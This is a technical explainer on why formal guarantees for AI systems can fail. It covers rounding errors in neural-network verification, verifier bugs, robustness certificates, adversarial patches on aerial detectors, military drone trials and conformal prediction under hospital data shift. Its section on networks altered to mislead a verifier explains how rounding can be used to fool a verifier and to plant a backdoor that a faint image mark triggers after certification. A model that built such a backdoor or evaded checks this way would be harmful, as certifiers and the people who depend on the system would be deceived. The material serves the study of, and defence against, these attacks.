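Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. The common "double precision" format keeps 53 binary digits. It can represent 2⁵³ (about nine million billion) and 2⁵³ + 2, but not 2⁵³ + 1, which lies exactly halfway between them. The standard rule for ties rounds this number down to 2⁵³, so the order of a sum can change its result:

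(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

A neuron may add hundreds of terms, and the description of a network does not normally specify the order in which they are added. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time. A graphics processor splits the sum among many cores and combines their partial totals, sometimes in a different order on each run. A compiler may reorder operations, or merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice.

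Single precision keeps only 24 binary digits, so the same failure occurs at 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Quantisation reduces precision much further by storing a network's weights as small integers to save memory and time. If the weights run from −1 to 1 and each gets eight bits, the available values are about 0.008 apart. Rounding can then move a weight by 0.004, and a neuron with 100 inputs of size 1 could be wrong by 0.4. A proof about the original network does not apply to the quantised one unless it allowed for errors that large.

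### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed program can produce. A verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound, even if it uses interval methods, which round each lower bound down and each upper bound up so that the exact answer lies between them.

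Suppose such a verifier computes the sum above in the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. No step needs rounding, so it reports 1 as both the lower and upper bound. These bounds are correct for exact arithmetic, but a program that adds the terms in the other order returns 0, which is outside them. The results can also differ when the verifier and the program use the same order but different precision. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, a verifier working in double precision reports exactly 1, while a program working in single precision returns 0.

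Bounds that hold for every order do exist. When a program adds n numbers, its total rounding error is at most about

(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. For the three numbers in the first example this comes to about 4, so a practically sound verifier could conclude only that the result lies between −3 and 5. In a deep network, this slack would add to the slack that verifiers already introduce when they approximate each neuron. Practical soundness is therefore harder to achieve and leaves more properties unproved.

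Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues argued in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021) that verifiers should treat the network as computers actually run it, with any order of operations that the hardware might use. They added that most complete verifiers, including Reluplex, could not guarantee correct results even for a network run in exact arithmetic, because the verifiers themselves used floating-point arithmetic without firm bounds on its error.

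### Networks altered to mislead a verifier

A sum that comes to 1 under some conditions and 0 under others can act as a switch. Zombori and colleagues built a small network around such a sum and gave it to MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the question into an optimisation problem for a general-purpose solver. They tried 8,500 combinations of settings with each of three solvers, and MIPVerify wrongly reported every time that no counterexample existed. The network's unusually large weights made it easy to spot, so they spread the effect of those weights over 20 or 50 layers. MIPVerify still gave the wrong answer for this version with all three solvers in more than 92% of cases at the weakest setting, and in every case at stronger settings.

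The same device can hide a backdoor. Zombori and colleagues described how to attach it to a network that reads handwritten digits, so that the combined network still passes verification. Once the network is deployed, a faint mark in one corner of the image triggers whatever behaviour the attacker has chosen.

A theoretically sound interval method would also be vulnerable to this kind of attack. An attacker can build a network containing a sum whose value depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and use that value to change the network's behaviour only on the machine where it will run. The verifier's bounds would then be correct for the harmless network it analysed but would not cover the behaviour of the deployed program.

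These attacks require someone who can alter the network and knows how it will run. A dishonest supplier could meet both conditions, since whoever submits a network for certification may also control how it runs in the product. Zombori and colleagues proposed a simple defence against their own attack: changing all the weights very slightly. This disrupts the attack, which depends on large numbers cancelling exactly, but barely affects an ordinary trained network. They expected other numerical attacks to be possible, so this defence does not replace a verifier that models the arithmetic.

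### Rounding in ordinary trained networks

Rounding errors can also make a proof false for a network that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained two image classifiers in a standard way, one on handwritten digits and one on small colour photographs. They chose 32 test images for each and darkened every image until MIPVerify could only just verify the classification as robust. They then looked for the permitted change that brought the network closest to an error, and nudged the pixels at random by no more than 0.0000002 at a time. If the running program classified any of the resulting images differently, the verification result was false.

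They repeated the search for five ways of computing the same convolution, the main operation in such networks. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

| Implementation | Digits: claims refuted (of 32) | Photographs: claims refuted (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
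| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors. It accounts for 32 of the 82 failures, so a developer who switches to it for speed makes the proof less likely to hold for the deployed program, even though the network itself is unchanged.

Jia and Rinard moved each image to the edge of what the verifier would accept, so the figure of 82 in 320 is not the rate at which rounding changes decisions in normal use. Their search always worked when the correct class led by less than 0.00000083, and in 18 cases the program's answer was already wrong before the search began. The largest lead it overcame was 0.00032. If rounding can move each score by at most δ, it can change the decision only when the top two scores are within 2δ of each other.

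How often a decision changes depends on the inputs a system receives, and neither team measured it. Jia and Rinard compared the first-layer outputs of the five implementations on all the digit test images and found that they usually differed slightly. Zombori and colleagues noted that ordinary networks work well even in low-precision arithmetic, because training makes them tolerant of small changes to their weights. Changed decisions are therefore probably rare, but that is not enough to meet a target of one failure in a billion hours.

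Developers can measure the disagreement rate for their own system by running recorded inputs through both a high-precision version and the deployed one and counting how often the outputs differ. This doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it takes much less work than testing accuracy. The 3/p rule gives the number of independent inputs needed to support a given rate. The test would reveal little about a deliberate backdoor, because the trigger might never appear in the recordings.

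### The Patriot clock error of 1991

In the examples so far, each decision starts afresh, but rounding errors can also build up over time. This happened in the conventional software of a US Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. On 25 February 1991, the battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which struck an army barracks and killed 28 soldiers.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second. As *The Patriot Missile Failure*, a university teaching page, explains, the software multiplied this count by 1/10 to get seconds, using 24-bit fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number has the same number of digits after the point. One tenth has no finite binary expansion, just as one third has no finite decimal expansion, so the software cut it short. It lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tenth of a second. There are 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours:

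3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, quotes timing errors of 0.0275 seconds after eight hours and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours. Johnston (2020), in *Case Study*, puts the resulting distance error at 687 metres, enough for the system to look for the Scud in the wrong place.

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigated for Congress, reported in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) that the battery had been running for more than 100 hours and that the tracking calculation became less accurate the longer the system operated. The designers had expected a mobile system that would operate for only a few hours at each site, over which the error stays around a hundredth of a second. Two weeks before the strike, the Army had received Israeli data showing a loss of accuracy after eight hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on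 26 February, the day after the strike.

A proof that the Patriot's tracking equations were correct over the real numbers would not have caught the error. An analysis of the program's arithmetic could have, if it also considered how long crews would leave the system running. The Patriot had no neural network, and its failure did not refute a formal proof.

### Bugs in the verifiers

Verifiers are programs too, and ordinary bugs cause some of their false proofs. These bugs are hard to find on a typical benchmark, because if one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the proof is right. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *SoundnessBench* by training 26 small networks with planted counterexamples. They kept the 206 counterexamples that strong automated searches could not find. Because each of these cases had a known counterexample,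 any tool that claimed a proof on one had to be wrong.

Two leading tools, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, reported false proofs on networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each small patch of an image with its mean. Both used the same library, which gave wrong bounds without warning when the patches did not sit edge to edge. The library's developers have fixed the bug. The 2023 version of a third tool, Marabou, reported false proofs in 29 of 30 cases on three networks. Its developers suspected a problem in how it worked with an outside solver, but the exact cause is unknown. The same version had also reported proofs for 100% of a benchmark of vision transformers at the 2023 verification competition. The other tools found no counterexamples, but the result later turned out to be unsound.

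Comparing the answers of several verifiers is also a weaker safeguard when the verifiers share a library. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that the competition settles some numerical disagreements by majority vote. Two tools with the same faulty component can outvote a correct one, for much the same reason that redundant versions of a program often fail together.

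Troxell and colleagues tested for the opposite error, using 225 cases designed to be robust. Marabou wrongly reported a violation in five of them, NeuralSAT in two and nnenum in one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT made no such errors. Many of these false alarms occurred when the permitted change was just below the largest safe one. The supposedly known answers for 22 cases rest on a numerical search for violations from 50 random starting points, which is good evidence but not a proof.

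False alarms waste engineers' time, but a false proof can lead them to put an unsafe network into service. In a separate test on networks that were not robust, Troxell and colleagues found a false proof from a popular verifier, which they did not name. The tool checked several ways a property could fail but reported only the result of the last check. Its developers also corrected this error. Both benchmarks are designed to find difficult cases, so they show that false proofs occur but not how common they are in typical use.

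Some verifiers now produce a proof that a separate program can check. This moves trust from a large, complicated tool to a smaller one, although Zhou and colleagues point out that the approach works only with particular verifiers. The proof may also still be about the real-number model rather than the deployed program.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is for the verifier to prove that the correct score leads by more than the numerical error. Inputs with a smaller lead then lose their guarantee. Someone also has to derive the error from the actual program, and the worst-case error can be large. For a neuron that adds 1,000 products of size at most 1, it is about 0.06 in single precision and about 10⁻¹⁰ in double precision, and errors from one layer feed into the next.

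Jia and Rinard warn against guessing a margin, such as verifying a network for changes of up to 0.1 and then claiming robustness up to 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the gap is wide enough. They found that a looser verifier, CROWN, was harder to exploit. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, so the slack in its bounds acted as a margin. They still exploited it with a network built for the purpose. A margin derived from the error bound for sums would work better against the simplest altered networks, because their huge weights make the bound so wide that the proof fails.

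Developers can instead fix the order of operations, so that the verifier can model the exact sequence of roundings. This may mean giving up fast algorithms and some parallel computing. A new compiler, library or processor can change the sequence, so each update requires a check and perhaps a new proof. Jia and Rinard recommend that any verifier that accounts for rounding specify the implementations its results cover.

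Integers add up exactly in any order, so fixed-point or integer arithmetic removes the problem of order as long as the total fits in the available space. Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, each exact sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. The program can then recover the exact sum by rounding its result to the nearest multiple, as long as s₀s₁ is more than twice the largest possible rounding error. Quantising the network may reduce its accuracy, and the proof has to be about the quantised version. In 2020, Jia and Rinard considered the training and verification of such networks relatively unexplored. Fixed-point arithmetic also leaves errors in constants, as it did in the Patriot's clock, so engineers have to bound these errors and how they accumulate.

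The most direct approach is to verify the compiled program itself, including each rounding step. This would also catch mistakes made in converting the network to code. Jia and Rinard found that methods for analysing floating-point programs had not yet been scaled to the millions of operations in a neural network. Controllers with a few hundred neurons are more promising candidates than image classifiers. A guarantee about the compiled program still depends on the processor carrying out its instructions correctly, which hardware tests can help to establish.

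## Certified robustness against real attackers in defence

Attackers try to make military sensors fail, so a guarantee about the sensors' software needs a threat model, the set of changes that the defender assumes an attacker can make. Most research on such attacks concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model give the wrong answer. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change smaller than the certified radius can alter the model's answer on a given input. The certificate supports the argument's third premise only if real attackers keep their changes inside the radius.

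### How randomised smoothing works

Verifiers that pass bounds through every layer are too slow or too imprecise for most large image classifiers. Randomised smoothing needs no access to the layers. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this method, meaning that nobody can guarantee robustness to larger changes from the vote shares alone. They measured the size of a change by its ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

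Suppose the classifier labels a share pA of an image's noisy copies "truck" and a share pB "car", the runner-up. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and an attacker moves the image a distance r. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, which limits how much the votes on the two images can differ, whatever the classifier's design.

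To find that limit, consider only the direction in which the attacker moves. The worst possible classifier answers "truck" up to a straight boundary across that direction and something else beyond it. The boundary must then lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the original image, where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations (0.99 becomes 2.33). Moving r towards the boundary reduces the share of "truck" to

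Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ)

By the same reasoning, the share of "car" rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). "Truck" wins until the two shares are equal, which gives the certified radius:

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, r is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, here scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker who spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over them can alter each by 0.003, or about three quarters of one grey level out of 255. The certificate does not cover turning a single pixel from black to white, which changes three values by 1 each, a distance of √3 or about 1.73.

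More noise would enlarge the radius, but a σ of 0.5 is already half the brightness range, and heavier noise makes the images harder to classify. Using more noisy copies helps only a little. The method cannot measure pA exactly, so it uses a lower confidence bound. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, pA is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 1.9. Ten million copies would raise it to about 2.4. The classifier must run once per copy, which is a heavy load for a computer on a small drone.

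### The best certified accuracies

Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and certifies to a given radius. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised this to 56% by also training the classifier on adversarial examples.

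Many recent methods clean each noisy copy before classifying it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits the best results to diffusion models, which are image generators that work by removing noise. At larger radii, these models estimate the noise inaccurately and pass distorted images to the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trained the classifier to handle this distortion and raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25. Each digit image has only 784 pixels, so a change of that size, spread evenly, shifts each pixel by about 11 grey levels.

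*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much larger gains on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It uses the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to an image. At an ℓ1 radius of 3, enough to turn one pixel from black to white, certified accuracy rose from 29.2% for the best earlier method to 81.0%. The new method approximates the network near each input by a linear model, which makes certification nearly ten times faster, but the certificates hold for the network itself only if the approximation error is also bounded.

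These figures cannot be ranked against each other because the datasets and norms differ. The samples can also be small. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certified 250 ImageNet images at each of three noise levels, and a score of 50% on 250 images has a margin of error of about six points either way. None of the datasets consists of military imagery.

### Whether a certificate makes a model secure

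Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. One of them works at DST Group, the Australian government's defence research organisation. They point out that the radius measures the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, even if the current answer is wrong. They imagine a classifier that ignores the image and gives the same answer 75% of the time. With σ = 0.5, it would earn a radius of 0.34 on every image. Laboratory testers can detect such a classifier by measuring its certified accuracy, but an operator in the field can't do this without knowing the right answers.

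An image that has already been attacked can also be certified. If an attacker changes the predicted label from "truck" to "tree" and pushes the image well past the boundary, smoothing will certify "tree". Attacked images may often have smaller certified radii because they tend to lie near a boundary, but Cullen and colleagues regard this as a rule of thumb without theoretical support. In their view, the absence of a certificate is the only reliable signal an operator can currently get from a certification method.

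Certificates can also help an attacker. If the certified radius is 1.16, no smaller change will work, so the attacker can skip those changes and search further out. Cullen and colleagues recommend that only trusted users see the radii. This protects against outsiders, but an enemy who captures a drone and copies its model can still compute them.

The attacker may also make changes that the norm measures badly. Cullen and colleagues show how much protection is lost when the defender certifies against one norm and the attacker uses another. If every value can change, an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees robustness only to changes of up to r/√d per value, where d is the number of values, which gives the 0.003 calculated above. Rotating an image by a few degrees changes most of its pixels by far more than that, although a person would still recognise the truck.

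The best reply is that a certificate can rule out an attack as the cause of an error when the defender knows the attacker's strength. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most ε, and the image the system receives has a certified radius larger than ε. The original image must then get the same answer, so the attack made no difference, even if the answer is wrong. Cullen and colleagues accept this. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone can justify a value of ε, and it is hard to see how they could for an enemy who can use printed patterns or paint.

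They also consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences. They support this mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, so how people respond to certificates remains an open question.

Other certificates use threat models closer to physical attacks. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes efforts to extend smoothing to regions of other shapes. To defend against patches, a model can classify each narrow vertical band of the image separately and count each result as a vote. With 224 overlapping bands, each 19 pixels wide, a patch 42 pixels wide touches at most 60 bands, so it can move at most 60 votes from the winning class to the runner-up. If the winning class leads by more than 120 votes, no such patch can change the result, whatever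 its colours.

Geometric certificates can use random rotations of an image instead of pixel noise. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the same vote shares as before, the smoothing formula gives a radius of 23 degrees. Rotating a digital image blends neighbouring pixels, so the proof must also allow for the resulting errors. Both approaches answer the complaint that certificates cover only faint pixel noise, but the defender still has to predict the kind of change and its maximum size.

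### Threats to a fielded sensor

The table compares the ℓ2 certificate with threats that a military system may face, using the radius of 1.16 from the worked example.

| Threat | What it changes | Does the certificate cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | A small area, by a large amount | Rarely. Changing each value by 0.5 in a patch of 20 by 20 pixels is a distance of 17 |
| Camouflage | The appearance of the whole object | No, unless the change is almost invisible |
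| Decoy | The object itself; the image is accurate | No. The model can give a stable, certified answer about a fake |
| Weather | Most of the image | No. Fog that lightens every value by 0.1 is a distance of 39 |
| Jamming | Navigation or communications | No. These signals do not pass through the image classifier |
| Poisoned training data | The model | Only against hidden triggers smaller than the radius |

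Many military systems also use detectors, which have to find objects in a scene as well as classify them. A certificate for a classifier does not show that a detector will find a truck.

### Physical tests on aerial detectors

Researchers have tested printed patches on aerial detectors, though *CBA* (2023) called such physical tests "somewhat scarce". Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, examined a YOLOv3 car detector adapted to overhead images. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. An optimiser adjusted each patch to lower the detector's confidence that a car was present, while keeping the patch smooth and its colours printable. One design covered about one square metre of the car's roof, and another surrounded the car with three long strips.

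The digital tests pasted the patterns into existing images. Without a patch, the detector's average precision, which reflects both missed cars and false alarms, was 56.2%. It fell to 6.0% with the optimised roof patch, 7.5% with the strips and 20.0% with a random pattern on the roof. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the optimised patterns, but the random pattern lowered average precision by about 70% as much as the optimised roof patch did. Their preferred measure, the detector's confidence score, gives their claim more support: it fell by 73% with the optimised roof patch and by 29% with the random one. Simulated weather alone cut average precision to 34.2%.

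The physical tests used printed patches and three cars, filmed in 5,225 frames from about 40 metres up and 2,126 frames from a drone at about 60 metres. Woo and Lee credit the table of results to earlier work, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), so the two papers are not independent evidence. Over the side street, roof patches left the detector with 20% to 34% of its usual confidence. In the car park, they left it with 21% in one test in shade, but 51% and 75% in two tests in sunlight. The strips had lowered confidence more than the roof patch in the digital tests, but they did worse outdoors, leaving the detector with 43% and 75% of its usual confidence.

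These percentages describe changes in the detector's confidence, not the share of cars it missed. If a detector normally scores a car at 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5, cutting its confidence to 25% of its normal level hides the car, but cutting it to 75% does not. The tests show that a printed pattern can seriously weaken an aerial detector when the attacker has access to the model. They don't show how well an enemy would do without that access, or against a system that also uses radar or follows a vehicle over time.

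A patch certificate would help only if its assumptions matched these designs. Three strips around a car violate the assumption of a single patch. A roof patch may be a small part of the image, but it can overlap most of the bands that show the car, so the winning answer may not have a large enough lead for the certificate to hold.

### GARD and SABER

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, 2019) created the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme because existing defences worked only against specific attacks chosen in advance. *GARD* sets out three aims: a theory of why machine-learning systems are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and tests based on realistic scenarios.

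GARD's public products are mostly for testing. They include Armory, a platform for repeatable evaluations of defences, and APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches on object detectors. The programme also further developed the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside GARD. According to DARPA (2021), the library handles attacks that fool a model, poison its training data, steal the model or extract information about the data. Google Research contributed a set of defences for researchers to practise breaking.

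Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office responsible for GARD, said that the programme had also built "state-of-the-art defenses". DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of the tools and the programme was due to end in fiscal 2024. Despite the programme's name, none of the products DARPA lists is a certificate for a fielded weapon or sensor. Better tests are still useful, because a defence that fails on Armory is unlikely to deserve trust in the field.

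DARPA's next programme is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody has practically demonstrated these laboratory attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to fielded systems "remain largely unknown". The programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground and air systems that the military could deploy within one to three years. The solicitation, DARPA's *HR001125S0009 SABER*, asks for assessments of how weaknesses specific to AI affect operations.

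DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes SABER, a 24-month programme of repeated exercises. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the work should run into 2027. SABER can measure how often its red team succeeds against a particular system, and it can combine attack methods that a certificate would treat separately. Its results will depend on the red team's skill, and a system that survives may still be vulnerable to attacks the team did not try.

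### Field trials in 2025 and 2026

Most of the failures that journalists have reported from recent trials were more ordinary. In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that used Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. The Wall Street Journal's account, excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, describes boats that rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number at more than a dozen. The idle boats became a hazard to other vessels, even though stopping is often the safe response to a fault, and crews spent the night towing them ashore. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise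 safely.

Anduril replied that a software fault had stopped several boats and that its engineers fixed it before testing resumed. Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, quotes the company's statement that "we do fail … a lot" and its argument that large integration exercises are the right place to discover faults. That is a fair defence of testing, but it does not address the sailors' complaint that company representatives had misguided the military.

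Two months later, off California, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Saronic built one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies the other. Reuters also reported that a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated under tow a few weeks before the collision, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. A single anonymous source with direct knowledge blamed both incidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment.

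Aircraft had similar problems. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites an Air Force summary of two crashes of Anduril's Altius drone during tests in November 2025. Another Anduril drone, the Ghost X, spun out of control during an exercise in Germany in January 2025. Anduril attributed this to a rotor problem and said it had since fixed it. The company called such cases isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. By the 3/p rule, even 2,000 hours without a crash would show only, with 95% confidence, that Altius crashes less than once in about 670 hours. Reuters could not establish how many Altius flights had failed.

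The first Ghost drones sent to Ukraine struggled against Russian electronic warfare, the clearest failure under attack in these reports. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril said that everyone had trouble with jamming early in the war, and that the Ghost X, which reached the front in December 2023, addressed the problem. In *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems*, Camacho (2026), who works for Parasoft, a seller of software-testing tools, uses the term "functional insufficiency" for cases in which every component works as designed but the system still behaves unacceptably, often because conditions differ from those its developers expected. A drone that follows its design but cannot navigate without satellites would be an example.

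None of these reports mentions an altered image or a misled classifier, so a pixel certificate would not have prevented any of the failures they describe. The absence of such cases is weak evidence about future attacks on perception, because exercises in home waters normally have no real enemy and a crew might never learn that a patch had hidden a vehicle from its drone. The reports do show that a developer can spend heavily on certifying a classifier without addressing more immediate causes of failure.

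Other trials have gone better. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* reports an announcement by the shipbuilder HII that two of its autonomous boats completed sea tests in December 2025, some in degraded conditions. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit confirmed that the prototype had met its main goals. The announcement gives no failure rate, and two boats are too few to establish a very low one.

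The Maritime Executive's *GAO* summarises an audit which found that the US Navy had fixed detailed requirements for some large unmanned vessels before developing the technology, which caused delays and kept the vessels' capabilities from evolving. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reported in October 2026, as one of the Navy's drone boats deployed for the first time, that key questions remained about how the Navy plans to use them. Engineers need answers to these questions to define an operational design domain and to decide which attacks belong in the threat model.

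## Statistical guarantees when hospital patients change

The premise that attackers and data stay within the assumptions can fail without an attack. A hospital can cause a distribution shift by opening a cancer ward, buying a new scanner or starting to serve another town. Medicine also has the same specification problem as camera images, because nobody can define exactly which test results belong to patients who will become seriously ill. Researchers therefore offer statistical guarantees, which limit how often a model's answer is wrong. Conformal prediction is a widely studied way to obtain them.

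### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers. The set is guaranteed to contain the true answer with a probability chosen in advance, such as 90%, called the coverage. In the common "split" version, developers train the model on some patients and reserve others with known outcomes for calibration.

Liang You, Dongwen Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, used the method on models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. It has three steps:

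1. Score the calibration patients. Each patient's score is one minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the predicted risk of death was 0.2, a patient who survived scores 0.2 and a patient who died scores 0.8.
2. Find the threshold. With n calibration patients and an accepted miss rate of α, sort the scores and take the r-th smallest, where r is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For 19 patients and α = 0.1, r is 18. Suppose the 18th smallest score is 0.62.
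3. Build the set. For a new patient, include every outcome whose score would be at or below the threshold. At a predicted risk of 0.30, "survives" would score 0.30 and "dies" 0.70, so the set contains only "survives". At a predicted risk of 0.45, the scores would be 0.45 and 0.55, so the set contains both.

A lower threshold, such as 0.40, would leave the patient with a risk of 0.45 with an empty set, and the hospital would need a rule for such cases. The coverage theorem is

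P(the set contains the true outcome) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee requires the calibration patients and the new patient to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. If there are no ties, the new patient's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the 20 patients in the example. The set misses the true outcome only if this score exceeds the 18th smallest of the other 19. That would put it in 19th or 20th place, so the chance of a miss is 2 in 20, or 10%.

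The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model produces high scores, which raise the threshold and enlarge the sets. Exchangeability is also weaker than the usual statistical assumption of independent draws from one distribution, as *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) points out. For example, patients picked at random without replacement from one hospital's list are exchangeable but not quite independent.

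The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over patients. A hospital that calibrates on 19 patients has about a one in twelve chance of getting a threshold that covers fewer than 80% of later patients. With 1,000 calibration patients, the true coverage is typically within about one percentage point of 90%.

### What average coverage can hide

If the sets contain the truth for 96% of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the total, and for 36% of the remaining tenth, coverage is still

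0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 36% = 90%

A 90% coverage guarantee allows a model to be wrong about up to 10% of patients, and those may be the patients who most need it. When fewer than 10% of patients die, a program that predicts "survives" for everyone has more than 90% coverage but misses every death.

Something close to this happened in the intensive-care study by You et al., which used 106,488 records from 82 US hospitals. The study divided the hospitals ten times into separate sets for training, choosing patient groups, calibration and testing.

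One of the researchers' models, built from many small decision trees, had an overall coverage of 89.5%. Among the patients who died, the prediction sets included "dies" for only 16.1%. The researchers then multiplied all the predicted odds of death by a constant and recalibrated. This figure fell to 2.4% with a factor of one quarter and rose to 59.3% with a factor of four, while overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%. The rescaling did not change how the model ranked the patients, so the difference would not have shown up in either average coverage or a measure of ranking.

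Calibrating separately by outcome and predicted risk raised coverage among the patients who died to 90.8%, but 63.7% of all patients received a set containing both outcomes. Although doctors would have a guarantee that covers deaths, for nearly two thirds of patients they would learn only that the patient might live or die.

Averages over hospitals can also mislead, because 85% coverage at one hospital and 95% at another average to 90%. The same study tested calibrating separately for groups defined by whether a hospital had recorded a particular measurement. The gains over ordinary calibration shrank when You and colleagues examined each hospital separately, mostly because opposite errors had cancelled in the pooled results. One model did slightly worse than with ordinary calibration, although the difference could be due to chance.

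### When the patients change

Changes in hospital data take several forms. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes but the risk for a given kind of patient does not, as when a hospital admits more elderly people but the risk at each age stays the same. In label shift, a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. In concept shift, the relationship between the data and the outcome changes, for example because a new treatment saves patients who, with the same test results, would previously have died.

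Label shift alone can break the coverage guarantee. Suppose that coverage is 96% for healthy patients and 36% for those with a disease, who make up a tenth of the total. If their share rises to three tenths, average coverage falls to

0.7 × 96% + 0.3 × 36% = 78%

The model works exactly as well as before on each kind of patient.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) measured coverage on CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Coverage met its target on new images from the original sources but fell below it on images from other sources. It also fell when the researchers resampled the original images to change the proportions of the classes.

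*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage for a group of models that predict chronic kidney disease fell from 97% on the original validation data to 22–25% on patients from MIMIC, a US hospital database. The target was 90%. One model gave a single answer for every MIMIC patient, and about three quarters of these answers were wrong, so a doctor who took a small prediction set as a sign of confidence would often have been misled.

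The 89.5% coverage in the intensive-care study is reassuring by comparison. Its calibration data came from about eight hospitals in each round, so they probably resembled the test hospitals more than a single curated dataset would have. The average guarantee can therefore hold reasonably well at new hospitals, though the theorem does not ensure this.

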